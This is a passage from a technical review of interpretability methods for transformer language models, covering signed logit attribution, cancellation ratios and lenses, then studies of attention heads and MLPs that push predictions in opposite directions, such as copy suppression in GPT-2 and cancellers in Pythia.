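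It is better to report signed scores in logits, together with a measure of how much they cancel, such as the cancellation ratio, which is the absolute value of the net score divided by the sum of the absolute scores. Here it is 0.5/5.5, or 0.09. A ratio of 1 means that no contribution opposes another, and 0 means that they cancel completely. Trędowicz and colleagues compute the same ratio for each patch of a video across the blocks of the network, because a patch can score low either when no block contributes evidence there or when the blocks' contributions oppose each other. They multiply the patch's score by the square of the ratio, which nearly removes patches with strong cancellation from the map. That may suit a heat map of evidence, but a study of opposition would need to keep those patches.

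The ratio depends on how finely one splits the layer. If the two heads are added together, attention scores +1 and the MLP −0.5, and the ratio is 0.33. If the whole layer is a single term, the ratio is 1. Splitting further can lower the ratio but never raise it, so ratios are comparable only at the same level of detail. The ratio also depends on the choice of tokens. The second token in the background example had scores of +1, +1 and +2, so the logit difference between the two tokens splits into +2, −3 and −2.5, with a ratio of 0.47.

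A low ratio doesn't by itself show organised opposition. If n scores were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the ratio would be about 1/√n, or about 0.07 for the 235 head-level terms of Gemma-2-2B.

On prompts with twelve examples, Gao and Gao found an average margin of +0.68 nats in Qwen3-4B. Attention contributed +0.66 in the last six layers and +0.14 in layers 21 to 29, while the late MLPs contributed −0.11. The ratio of the net contribution to the sum of the absolute contributions is about 0.75, which suggests little opposition between these groups. But the last six layers contain 192 heads, and their total can't be used to tell how much those heads oppose each other.

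### Reading the whole state with the logit lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the state after an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this aggregate view of the stream with direct logit attribution, which isolates what one layer or head added to it.

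Scoring a layer by averaging the gradient along its path, as described above, gives exactly the change in the token's lens reading from one layer to the next. Like a score summed by layer, the lens therefore shows how far a layer moved the prediction but not whether the layer's parts worked together.

The lens also assumes that middle layers already use the output directions of the last layer. Fitted lenses drop this assumption by first transforming the intermediate state with a map estimated from a corpus of text. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses one such lens, the tuned lens, to correct a bias in the direct scores of early heads.

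A fitted lens's readings can depend on the text used to fit it. He et al. fitted the same type of lens to English and to Chinese text and applied both to identical states of Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens on every prompt, whereas refitting on the same language changed the top token on at most 10 percent of prompts. They tested readings of whole states, but a component's score through such a lens would presumably depend on the fitting text as well.

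Their own method splits the token's unembedding vector into features learned from the unembedding matrix and leaves the lens unchanged. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the plain logit lens in Qwen3.5-2B puts "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect". The features' signed contributions add up to 20.43, the largest coming from features for software defects, and a reconstruction error of −0.06 accounts for the difference. Across six models, the median error on such logit differences was 10 percent, and the reconstruction gave the right token the higher logit in 93 percent of cases.

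### Measuring from zero or from a baseline

A contribution measured from zero includes whatever the component writes on every text. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, measured this constant part in the residual stream of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Between layers 2 and 28, the stream's average length grew from 25.9 to 131.9, while the length of its mean over a corpus stayed between 0.33 and 0.44 of that average.

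The embeddings supply almost none of this mean. It comes from small average vectors that each attention and MLP sublayer writes. Through layer 27, these vectors have lengths of about 1 to 4 and cosines of 0.10 to 0.77 with the mean near the end of the network. Contributions in Phi-2 therefore share a component that doesn't depend on the current text, so cosines between them tend to understate how much their text-specific parts oppose each other. The distortion in a single token's logit is probably smaller, at least from the middle layers, where the mean's cosine with the nearest unembedding vector is only about 0.15.

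Giving the model's biases a separate term removes only some of the constant part. Fixed parameters accounted for 41 to 47 percent of the mean direction in Phi-2. They accounted for none of it in Qwen2.5-1.5B, TinyLlama and SmolLM2, which have no such biases and recompute the whole direction for each input.

An analyst can subtract each component's average over a corpus, but the result depends on the corpus. The mean direction estimated from prose had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98 with the mean direction from other prose, and 0.76 to 0.84 with the one from code. The constant part also affects the output. Most neurons in Phi-2's MLPs stay off because this direction keeps them below their activation threshold. When Tuomi removed the stream's projection on it at layer 6, the predictions changed by a KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) of 1.43. Removing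 the same amount along a random direction changed them by 0.02.

A matched second prompt gives a sharper baseline than a corpus average. In *Contrastive Projection* (2026), Tuomi runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, subtracts one state from the other, and projects the difference on the unembedding vectors. For "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", the ordinary logit lens on Phi-2 gives words like "not", "made" and "more" in the middle layers for both prompts. Projecting the difference gives "fried", "crispy" and "delicious" from layer 8 onwards. Reversing the sign gives "grooming" and "Paw".

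The same subtraction works for single components. At the word "dog" in layer 4, the MLP's outputs on the two prompts differed by a vector of length 20.0, and the attention outputs by one of length 3.8. The word "fried" appeared only in the MLP's difference. When Tuomi subtracted the average of a hundred prose sentences instead of the second prompt, food words did not appear until layer 24.

The two prompts need to match at the first token and at the word where the state is read. The first token's vector is often extremely long (941 at layer 8 of Phi-2, against about 45 for other tokens), so a trivial difference there outweighs the others. Writing "the" for "The" in one prompt lowered the highest-ranked food word from rank 3 to rank 12 at layer 20. A mismatch at the word where the state is read has a similar effect. When that word was "boring" in one prompt and "dull" in the other, the difference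 in the first layer was up to ten times as long as with matching words.

Tuomi skips the final normalisation, which preserves the top few tokens, but the results aren't in logits. To make component scores add up to the actual change in a logit, one has to divide each run's contributions by that run's own ρ before subtracting. The top tokens also depend on the network. In five Pythia models that differed only in their random initialisation, the top ten tokens for the same contrasts overlapped by only 8 percent, although the contrast favoured the expected concept in all twenty cases.

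Contrasting prompts, like any change of baseline, can reverse the sign of a head's score. If two heads have scores with opposite signs in a contrast, their effects change in opposite directions between the prompts, but both heads may still promote the same token.

### Carrying scores back through earlier components

A direct score doesn't account for what later components do with a contribution, including whether they erase it. It credits the last component to write in the output direction, even if that component only passed on an earlier component's result. When Gao and Gao flipped a class in the prompt, the margin swung by 1.33 nats, of which attention in layers 21 to 29 directly wrote only 0.36. But in a patching test on shorter prompts, just twenty heads from those layers carried about 60 percent of the change, partly through later heads that read their output.

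ALTI-Logit, introduced by Ferrando and colleagues, was an early attempt to trace signed scores back to the input tokens. It splits each layer's attention output by source position and scores each part by its effect on the target token's logit. A source position in a middle layer already holds a mixture of input tokens, so the method estimates each token's share and divides the position's score accordingly. In their example, two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits, and the word "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, so it receives 5 + 1 = 6 logits.

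"Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions" tested whether the highest-scoring words were the ones that determine the correct grammatical form, such as the subject a verb must agree with. ALTI-Logit did better on average than methods based on gradients or on deleting words. The version without mixing proportions did about equally well, except when the relevant word was far from the prediction.

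Only the last step of ALTI-Logit can make a token's score negative. The mixing proportions are non-negative and sum to one, so an input token can't get a negative share for cancelling part of another token's contribution inside a middle layer. The method also doesn't distribute the MLPs' own logit updates among the input tokens.

UNPACK, a method from Chen and colleagues, keeps the sign of each contribution at every step. It treats attention heads and MLPs as the same kind of lookup, which returns a weighted sum of values. The values come from source positions in a head and from neurons in an MLP. UNPACK fixes the weights in these sums at those computed for the given prompt and works backwards from the direct logit scores.

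UNPACK first divides an MLP's credit among its neurons, in proportion to how far each neuron's output points along the target direction or, deeper in the recursion, along the vector that the MLP wrote. It then divides each neuron's credit among the earlier components, in proportion to what each added to the neuron's input. For an attention head, it divides the credit among source positions, then gives a third each to the components that contributed to the query, the key and the value. This equal split is a convention. The process repeats until all the credit has reached the embeddings.

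Dividing by the net contribution is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If contributions of 3, −2 and −0.5 feed a neuron with a credit of 1, dividing by their net gives them credits of 6, −4 and −1. After a second step of the same kind, the largest credit is 36. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions. Here it divides by 4.4, and the credits become 0.68, −0.45 and −0.11.

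These shares add up to 0.11, so most of the credit is lost. The floor takes effect whenever the cancellation ratio is below 0.8. Without a floor, the method ranked input tokens no better than chance on 15 short prompts, but it passed on all 15 with floors from 0.2 to 2 times the absolute sum. A floor above 1 times the absolute sum shrinks the credit at every step, so the test evidently depends on how the tokens are ranked and hardly at all on how much credit each one gets.

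In one of their three main tests, Chen and colleagues found that their scores for how strongly one component feeds others predicted the damage from cutting those connections. Within-layer rank correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. But the scores come from the split of each component's input, before the recursion begins, so the result doesn't support the recursion itself.

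The paths UNPACK finds largely match connections already known from patching. Wang and colleagues had used patching to identify which heads in GPT-2 small complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice", and how those heads connect. For each of three known connections, UNPACK found the expected type of head in at least 95 percent of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better. It also correctly showed that the heads that suppress the repeated name act mainly on the queries of the heads that copy a name, ranking them first among the heads feeding those queries and tenth among those feeding the keys.

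In the test that sets input embeddings to zero, UNPACK scored 0.085 on 300 sentences, against 0.066 for AttnLRP and about zero for a random order. Information Flow Routes, a method whose scores are never negative, reached 0.084, so getting the signs right barely improves the score on this test. Prompts that repeat a name provide a better test. Across 100 such prompts, the first mention of the repeated name received 22.2 percent of the positive credit for predicting that name over the correct one, and the second mention received 7.3 percent. In control sentences with three different names, the third name received 23.9 percent for predicting itself and 8.7 percent for predicting another name. Repetition thus removed the credit that a name normally gets for being copied. The second mention's score was still positive, so its sign alone would not have revealed the suppression.

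These results also have the baseline problem. The rankings of known connections leave out layer 0 because its heads received high credit on every prompt. When Chen and colleagues switched to the control sentences, the known heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while those in layer 0 hardly changed. Chen and colleagues compare layer 0 to a bias term. They had no matched control for a second task, completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The expected components ranked in the top four when layer 0 was excluded and mostly around tenth when it was included, and they could not use the scores alone to separate the constant part from the task-specific part.

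## Attention heads in one layer that push opposite ways

Heads in the same layer can't read one another's output, so when two of them push a prediction in opposite directions, the opposition comes from their trained weights. Researchers have documented this in single-layer models and in models with dozens of layers. It is less clear why training produces this opposition, and the reason probably varies from case to case.

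### The smallest case: two heads in one layer

In indirect object identification, a model has to choose the name that a sentence hasn't repeated. For example, it should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Adhikari (2025) trained tiny transformers on a simplified version of this task in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*. Each input consists of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker where the model must answer. With six names, there are 60 possible inputs. The models have an eight-dimensional residual stream and no MLPs or normalisation, so the heads' contributions add directly in the logits.

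A model with one head fails because it attends about equally to the two names and copies both, giving each a probability of about 50 percent. A one-layer model with two heads and the same number of parameters gets every input right.

Adhikari projected each head's output onto the output directions of the right and wrong names, and onto the sum and difference of those directions. The first head's output lies closest to the sum, so it raises both names. The second head's output lies closest to the difference, so it raises the right name and lowers the wrong one. With made-up numbers, an idealised version looks like this:

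| | Right name | Wrong name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Head 2 | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Layer | +4 | 0 | +4 |

The two heads push the right name's logit in the same direction, but their effects on the wrong name's logit cancel. If the two names' output directions are perpendicular and equally long, the heads' outputs are also perpendicular, so the heads have opposite effects on the wrong name's logit even though their output vectors don't point in opposite directions. The opposition also doesn't show up in the logit difference between the names, because head 1 contributes zero to it.

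The real heads don't fit this description exactly, because the second head's output also has a part along the sum direction, as Adhikari acknowledges. How the second head produces the contrast is only partly explained. It attends to the last name and to the name that isn't repeated. Judging by the eigenvalues of its weights, it copies a token along some dimensions and inverts it along others.

A model can also solve the task without opposing heads. In a model with two layers of one head each, the second head relies on the first head's output. When Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries, accuracy fell to almost zero. When trained without position information, the two-head model reached only about 70 percent accuracy, and both heads attended mostly to the unrepeated name.

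### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

Opposing heads first attracted attention in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. In the patching study of the name task described earlier, Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) found three "name mover" heads, which attend to the correct name from the end of the sentence and raise its logit. One of them is head 10.0 (layer 10, head 0, counting from zero). Head 10.7, in the same layer, attends to the same name but lowers its logit. Wang and colleagues called it a negative name mover. Its purpose was unclear because it works against the correct answer.

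McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained the head by studying it on ordinary text. Its main role there has three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 matches this prediction against the earlier tokens and attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for the correct word, "war".

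The same steps explain why head 10.7 lowers the correct name's logit on the name sentences. The name movers in layer 9 have already raised that logit, and the name appears earlier in the sentence, so head 10.7 suppresses it just as it would an incorrect repeat.

Evidence for the third step comes from the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated, for every token in the vocabulary, which logits the head would change if it attended only to that token. For 84.7 percent of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78 percent of the time.

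For the second step, they used a token's output direction as the head's query, as if the model were predicting that token, and compared it with every token as a key. The matching token got the highest attention score for 95.7 percent of the vocabulary. A head that matches similar tokens might give the same result, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits. But the match was much weaker when they used token embeddings on both sides, which suggests that the head responds to predictions.

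They then tested how much of the head's behaviour these steps account for. They allowed the head to use only the 5 percent of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From each of these it could write only along that token's output direction, and only negatively. They measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, and compared this with mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over many texts:

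effect explained = 1 − (average divergence with the restricted head) / (average divergence with the head ablated)

Restricting both what the head writes and which tokens it uses kept 76.9 percent of its direct effect on the logits, which accounts for most of its effect on the model's loss. Restricting only what it writes kept 81.1 percent, and restricting only which tokens it uses kept 95.2 percent. In the 1 percent of cases where ablating the head mattered most, the full restriction kept 88.1 percent. Almost a quarter of the direct effect overall remains unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues say they can't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act.

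Copy suppression lowers the model's loss on ordinary text. Half of the head's benefit comes from 5 percent of completions, and 80 percent of a sample of these fit the three steps. The proposed reason is that copy suppression improves calibration, the match between the model's probabilities and how often the predicted tokens occur. Text often repeats itself, so copying is a useful default, but the components that copy make the model overconfident in the repeated token. A later head that reduces this confidence improves predictions on average, though it worsens them when the repeated token is correct.

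This explains why such a head is useful once the others copy too much, but not why training doesn't make them copy less. One possible reason is that a copying head can't read the combined prediction of the others in its layer, while a head in a later layer can, and so can reduce the total only when it is too high. If so, the function of head 10.7 is to counter components in earlier layers, including the name movers in layer 9, and its opposition to head 10.0 is a side effect of both reading the same state. McDougall and colleagues say they don't know why models form these heads. They found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

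### Writers and cancellers in Pythia

Head 10.7 was discovered on one task in one model. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) looked for opposing heads more systematically, in Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt shows four pairs of digits from 0 to 7, labelled A or B by a hidden rule, then a fifth pair for the model to label. In the "hierarchical" task, the rule is one of four comparisons, such as whether the digits add up to more than 7. In the "modular" task, the rule is whether the digits' sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The score is the right label's margin over the wrong one, in nats, as in Gao and Gao's study.

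Wang chose the heads in two stages. The first used direct logit attribution to find heads whose contribution to the right label changed when the labels in the examples were shuffled. Wang also included the heads with the largest unadjusted scores, positive or negative, which gave 20 to 30 candidates for each combination of model and task.

The second stage compared pairs of prompts with the same final question but different rules in the examples. Wang ran the model on one prompt but set the head's direct contribution to the output to the value it had on the other, "clean" prompt. The head's effect is the share of the difference between the two prompts that this change accounts for:

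effect = (score with the head's clean contribution − score on the other prompt) / (score on the clean prompt − score on the other prompt)

Heads with a statistically significant average effect of at least +5 percent are "writers", and those at −5 percent or below are "cancellers". The average includes only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5 nats, about half of them. The six combinations produced 54 writers and 27 cancellers, though some heads count twice because they appear in both tasks.

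The groups then stayed fixed while Wang tested them on 500 new prompts per combination, setting their outputs to zero:

| Task and model | Writers, cancellers | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy before and after removing cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 8, 6 | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% → 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | 9, 4 | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% → 60.0% |
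| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 10, 4 | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% → 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | 8, 3 | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% → 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | 8, 6 | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% → 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | 11, 4 | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% → 59.8% |

In all six cases, removing the writers lowered the score and removing the cancellers raised it. On the hierarchical task in the smallest model, removing both groups together (14 heads) barely changed the score, so an experimenter who ran only that test would have concluded that the heads didn't matter. If we treat the two group effects as contributions, their cancellation ratio is 0.07, compared with 0.66 for the modular task in the 1B model. The effect of removing both groups was within 0.09 nats of the sum of the separate effects. This is relevant to whether the groups react to each other, which is covered in the section on ablation.

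The near-perfect cancellation depends partly on the baseline. When Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zero, removing the writers lowered the score by 0.34 nats, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both lowered it by 0.17. The two groups still had opposite effects, but those effects no longer nearly cancelled.

The accuracy gains of 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points are harder to interpret. Before ablation, the models chose correctly between two labels only 55 to 61 percent of the time. If all the rules and digit pairs are equally likely, always giving the label for "condition not met" would be right about 61 percent of the time on the hierarchical task and 71 percent on the modular one. An ablation could therefore improve accuracy just by making the model favour one label. Something like this may have happened with the writers. Replacing them with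 their averages lowered the score on the modular task in all three models but raised accuracy by 4 to 9 points. The change in score is therefore better evidence of opposition than the change in accuracy.

The title's claim about function-vector heads also goes beyond what Wang's method of selecting heads supports. Function vectors are sums of head outputs that can induce a task in a new prompt. The standard method picks the heads by their effect on prompts with corrupted examples. Wang used a different method and acknowledges that the overlap between the two sets of heads is unknown.

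#### What the cancellers respond to

Writers direct 34 to 52 percent of their attention to the labels in the examples. Cancellers direct 9 to 17 percentage points less to the labels and more to the comma and space at the start of the prompt. Despite this shift, most cancellers seem to do more than add a constant. When Wang split each head's score by source position, as described earlier, content in the examples or the question dominated for 20 of the 27 cancellers.

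A further test kept the attention weights fixed and shuffled the value vectors between positions. In each case, this removed 52 to 83 percent of the most negative canceller's score. In the 410M model, that canceller is head 4 of layer 11 on both tasks, and almost all of its negative score comes from the example labels. The suppression therefore depends on which value vector the head reads at each position.

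#### Layers that contain both

Writers and cancellers often share a layer. According to the appendix, 19 of the 27 cancellers are in a layer that also has a writer for the same task and model. In the 410M model, the shared layers are 10 and 11. In the two larger models, they are layers 10 to 13, although not all of these are shared on both tasks.

The clearest case is layer 13 of the 1B model on the hierarchical task. Head 5 contributes +18.3 percent of the difference between paired prompts and head 1 contributes −20.2 percent, for a net of −1.9 percent. On the modular task, two heads in the same layer contribute +21.3 and +5.7 percent, and a third contributes −17.5 percent. These totals omit heads below the 5 percent threshold, so they aren't the layer's full contribution.

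Wang also reports that 23 of the 27 cancellers have a writer in an earlier layer. A canceller could therefore be responding to an earlier writer, as head 10.7 responds to earlier name movers.

#### Roles on other tasks

Wang tested the groups found on one rule task by removing them on the other. The writers still supported the right label, and the cancellers still suppressed it. The results differed on word tasks, which Wang tested only in the 410M model. On country–capital prompts, removing either canceller group raised the right answer's logit, by 0.14 or 0.23. On antonyms, removing the cancellers from the hierarchical task lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, so these heads appear to support the right answer there. Head 4 of layer 11 also changed roles, but removing it lowered the antonym logit by only 0.07.

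The word tasks measure a single logit, which may include an offset shared by all tokens, so the reversal on antonyms needs checking with a logit difference.

Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect can also leave out most of one group. On the hierarchical task, the 20 heads with the largest effects under mean ablation included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the modular task, the top 20 included 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13 cancellers.

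### Heads that promote competing answers

The opposing heads described so far lower the logit of an answer that other heads raise, but heads can also oppose each other by promoting different answers. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland. They scored each head by how much it favoured the memorised answer, Warsaw, over the one in the prompt. "Memory heads" favour Warsaw and "in-context heads" favour London. A memory head might raise Warsaw's logit without ever lowering London's, in which case it opposes an in-context head only in its effect on the difference between the two logits.

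In Pythia-1.4B, the strongest memory head was head 7 of layer 15. Across almost 63,000 prompts, multiplying its value vectors by a negative number, which reverses its contribution, raised the share of in-context answers from 26 to 86 percent and reduced the share of memorised answers from 43 to 4 percent. Strengthening the chosen in-context head, in layer 19, raised the share of in-context answers by only 12 percentage points. Pushing the model towards the memorised answer was also harder, as no change to a single head raised the share of memorised answers above about 50 percent.

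Yu and colleagues chose the heads whose scaling had the largest effect, without looking for pairs in the same layer. In Pythia-2.8B, the two chosen heads are heads 17 and 31 of layer 17, so one layer promotes two competing answers at once. In the other two models they studied, the chosen heads are in different layers.

Part of the effect in Pythia-1.4B comes from a change in how the model phrases its answer. Before the intervention, about 8,000 answers began with "The capital of [country] is". Afterwards, more than 57,000 did, and 92 percent of those gave the city from the prompt. Reversing the head may therefore make the model copy the prompt's sentence instead of directly changing its choice between two cities. The head also seems specific to geography. Its weights mostly promote place names, and on a dataset of facts from many fields the same intervention reduced both memorised and in-context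 answers.

Both answers can also come from training. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models on invented biographies. Half of the biographies were about people whose details came in two conflicting versions, such as two different universities. The paper compares GPT-2 XL trained on these texts with a copy trained on only one version. According to the logit lens, both models' predictions became steadily more certain through the middle layers. From layer 40 of 48, the copy's predictions became more certain still, while those of the model trained on conflicting facts became less certain.

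For each conflict, Pham and colleagues took the 30 heads that contributed most to each of the two answers and dropped those that appeared on both lists. On average, between 7 and 14 heads remained, depending on the model. Many of the heads that raise one answer therefore also raise the other and contribute little to the choice between them. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing all 30 heads on one answer's list switched the model to the other answer in 43 percent of cases, while zeroing only the heads specific to that answer did so in 84 percent.

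Fewer heads were specific to one answer in conflicts drawn from real facts than in invented ones. The set of heads also varied from conflict to conflict. Heads that were on the lists in at least half of the conflicts could switch the answer in at most 52 percent of the invented cases and 29 percent of the real ones. Pham and colleagues conclude that a model probably retrieves the two facts through separate circuits, and that the stronger signal determines the answer, but they caution that a better search might still find a shared mechanism for resolving conflicts.

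### A layer that reads both sides of a conflict

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied a similar conflict in Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and chooses between answer options. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token where the model produces the option's score. They moved each name to another option's description and counted how often the model chose the option with the right name, even though its description was now wrong. Their fine-tuned version of the model did this on 67 percent of a sample of 320 questions.

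Blocking attention from each marker to its option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced the rate to 16 percent. Blocking attention to the description instead raised the rate from 75 to 91 percent on the held-out half of the sample. So the markers attend to two conflicting sources within the same few layers, and the stronger one determines the answer.

To see which heads were responsible, Khan and colleagues replaced the output of each of the 448 heads with its average and measured the score of the option with the right name minus that of the option with the right description. They added up the positive and negative effects separately for each layer. The totals favouring the name were largest in layers 15, 11, 12, 0 and 16, and the totals against it were largest in layers 16, 17 and 8, so layer 16 had among the largest totals in both directions.

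The individual effects are weak evidence. They come from 80 questions, and single-head effects on the rate are reported to be within the noise. Replacing the ten heads that worked most strongly against the name raised the rate from 75 to 83 percent on the held-back half, which suggests that the negative group is real. But replacing a head also changes what later layers do, so the totals include both the head's own contribution and the later layers' responses to it.

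Blocking attention to the names in layer 16 alone lowered the rate by 41 points, the largest effect of any single layer. Replacing all 16 of the layer's heads with their averages did not lower the rate by even 5 points. This is most likely because replacing all the heads stops the layer from reading descriptions as well as names, and the two effects largely cancel. The interventions aren't perfectly matched, since blocking attention to the names redistributes it to other tokens. Even so, testing only whole layers would have missed the layer where reading the name matters most.

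### Why training produces opposing heads

Adhikari's two-head model needs both opposing heads to get the right answer. A head that lowers a logit may therefore be doing part of the calculation, so a negative score alone does not indicate a fault.

Calibration is the best-supported explanation for head 10.7, because McDougall and colleagues measured the head's benefit on ordinary text. Copy suppression alone probably doesn't account for the effect of the Pythia cancellers, although head 4 of layer 11 does something similar, getting its negative score from labels already in the prompt. A head that suppressed whichever label the model favoured would hurt when the model was right and help when it was wrong. The 410M model was right on only 55 percent of the hierarchical prompts, so these effects should nearly balance, unless the head acts more strongly when the model is right. But removing the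 cancellers moved the score towards the right label by 0.29 nats on average.

Another explanation is that heads have different roles on different tasks. Training adjusts weights to reduce the average loss over all text, so it can keep a head that hurts on one task if it helps enough on others. Head 10.7 also fits this explanation, since it hurts on the name sentences but helps overall. For the Pythia cancellers, the main evidence is the result on antonyms, which comes from one group in one model and a single logit. Almost any head will help on some task if one tries enough tasks, so the explanation needs evidence that a head's help elsewhere outweighs its harm.

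The opposition could also be interference from superposition that training hasn't removed. Wang's finding that the cancellers' effects are consistent across prompts and depend on content doesn't rule this out, because interference between two fixed directions would have both properties. The size of the effects is some evidence against it. In the 410M model, whose stream has 1,024 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, whereas the strongest canceller undoes 22 percent of the difference between paired prompts. However, trained directions aren't random, and many small overlaps can add up.

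There is clearer evidence that fine-tuning can leave an old pathway in place while strengthening an opposing one. Khan and colleagues trained a version of Laya on examples with altered names, to teach it to rely on the descriptions. It then followed a misplaced name only 11 percent of the time. When they blocked attention to the descriptions, this version and another trained the same way followed the name 56 to 58 percent of the time.

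Removing the cancellers and then measuring the loss on ordinary text would help to separate these explanations. If the loss rises, the heads are useful somewhere; otherwise, they are more likely to be leftovers. McDougall and colleagues ran this test on head 10.7, but Wang tested the cancellers only on the two rule tasks and the two word tasks.

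## Attention against MLP within one layer

Attention and the MLP can push a prediction in opposite directions, just as two heads can. But in most models the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has written to it, so the MLP's output can partly be a response to attention. One of the more detailed measurements of this opposition comes from a model that often uses a word that the prompt forbids.

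### A forbidden word in Qwen2.5-7B

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Shailesh Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, on 2,500 prompts with one obvious answer, such as "The capital of France is". Each prompt had a plain version, used to measure the probability the model gave the obvious word, and a version that forbade that word. When the probability was below 0.2, the model used the forbidden word in 5 percent of its answers to the second version. When the probability was 0.8 or higher, the figure was 44 percent.

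For the internal measurements, a prompt counts as a failure if the model's top-choice answer contains the forbidden word, and as a success otherwise. The group with a plain probability of 0.8 or more had 465 successes and 438 failures. On the plain versions, the word's first token had an average probability of 0.93 in the successes and 0.94 in the failures. The instruction lowered it to 0.22 in the successes but only to 0.86 in the failures.

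According to the logit lens, the word has almost no probability before layer 22, and successes and failures separate between layers 22 and 27, the last layer (counting from zero). Rana scored each sublayer's output with direct logit attribution, keeping the final gain and scale. The table below shows the averages for layer 27 with the instruction present. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

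| | MLP | Attention | Net | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | +9.66 | −1.18 | +8.48 | 0.78 |
| Failures | +12.43 | −0.78 | +11.65 | 0.88 |
| Failures minus successes | +2.77 | +0.40 | +3.17 | |

The MLP accounts for 2.77 of the 3.17 logits between the successes and the failures, or about 87 percent. Attention and the MLP make contributions of opposite sign, but attention offsets only about 12 percent of what the MLP adds in the successes and 6 percent in the failures.

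The final normalisation can't explain this pattern by itself. If the failures differed only in having a smaller final state, dividing by a smaller number would push all their scores further from zero, including attention's negative one. But attention's score is closer to zero in the failures.

It is less clear that the layer favours the forbidden word. In the successes, the word's lens probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls, even though layer 27 adds 8.48 to its logit. This can happen if the layer raises competing tokens' logits by more, or if the change in the residual stream's norm shrinks the word's lead from earlier layers. The study also measures a single logit instead of the difference between two, so part of the +9.66 may be an offset shared by every token.

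The comparison between groups is more reliable because it removes any offset the groups share. But Rana points out that failures have a high probability for the forbidden word by definition, so part of the difference in suppression follows from how the groups were defined. The same is true of the logits, since once prompts are sorted by whether the model output the word, some component has to account for the word's higher score. The 87 percent only identifies which sublayer of the last layer wrote most of the difference.

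The scores also cover only the word's first token, which may begin other words too. This probably explains why the first token still has a probability of 0.22 in the successes, even though the instruction lowered the probability of the whole word by 0.90. The main results also held on the 1,071 prompts whose target is usually a single token.

The attention weights barely differ between the groups. Averaged over heads and layers, the weight from the answer position to the forbidden word's mention is 0.012 in the successes and 0.011 in the failures, and the weight to "Do not" is 0.006 in both. The heads may still be moving different vectors with the same weights. The average could also hide individual heads whose weights differ between the groups in opposite directions.

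### What replacing activations adds

Direct scores leave out the MLP's response to attention, so Rana also used activation patching on 250 prompts. The prompts covered all levels of plain probability, and half were failures. In each run with the instruction, Rana replaced one activation at the answer position with its value from the plain run.

Replacing the attention output of a single layer changed the word's probability by at most 0.10 on average. In the successes, replacing the whole state raised the probability by at most 0.07 after any layer up to 25, by 0.24 after layer 26 and by 0.38 after layer 27. In the failures, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15.

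Layer 27 is the last layer, so replacing its final state with the plain run's gives exactly the plain run's prediction. The 0.38 is therefore just the average difference between the plain prompt and the instructed one. It would be the same whatever mechanism produced that difference, so it isn't evidence about layer 27.

When the state after layer 25 is restored to its plain value, most of the suppression comes back by the end of the network. The restored answer position holds no trace of the instruction, so layers 26 and 27 must get it from other positions, which only attention can do. Attention therefore seems essential to the suppression, even though the MLP accounts for most of the difference in direct scores at layer 27. The MLP's push is probably smaller in the successes partly because of what attention has brought in.

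This also helps explain why replacing one layer's attention output has so little effect. The other late layers still retrieve the instruction, and the state already contains what earlier layers retrieved.

Together, the two measures suggest that the instruction takes effect late, that it reaches the answer position through attention, and that the last MLP contributes most of the difference between success and failure in that layer's direct scores. They don't show that the MLP overrides attention, or that weakening the MLP would make the model comply, because the study did not patch any MLP outputs.

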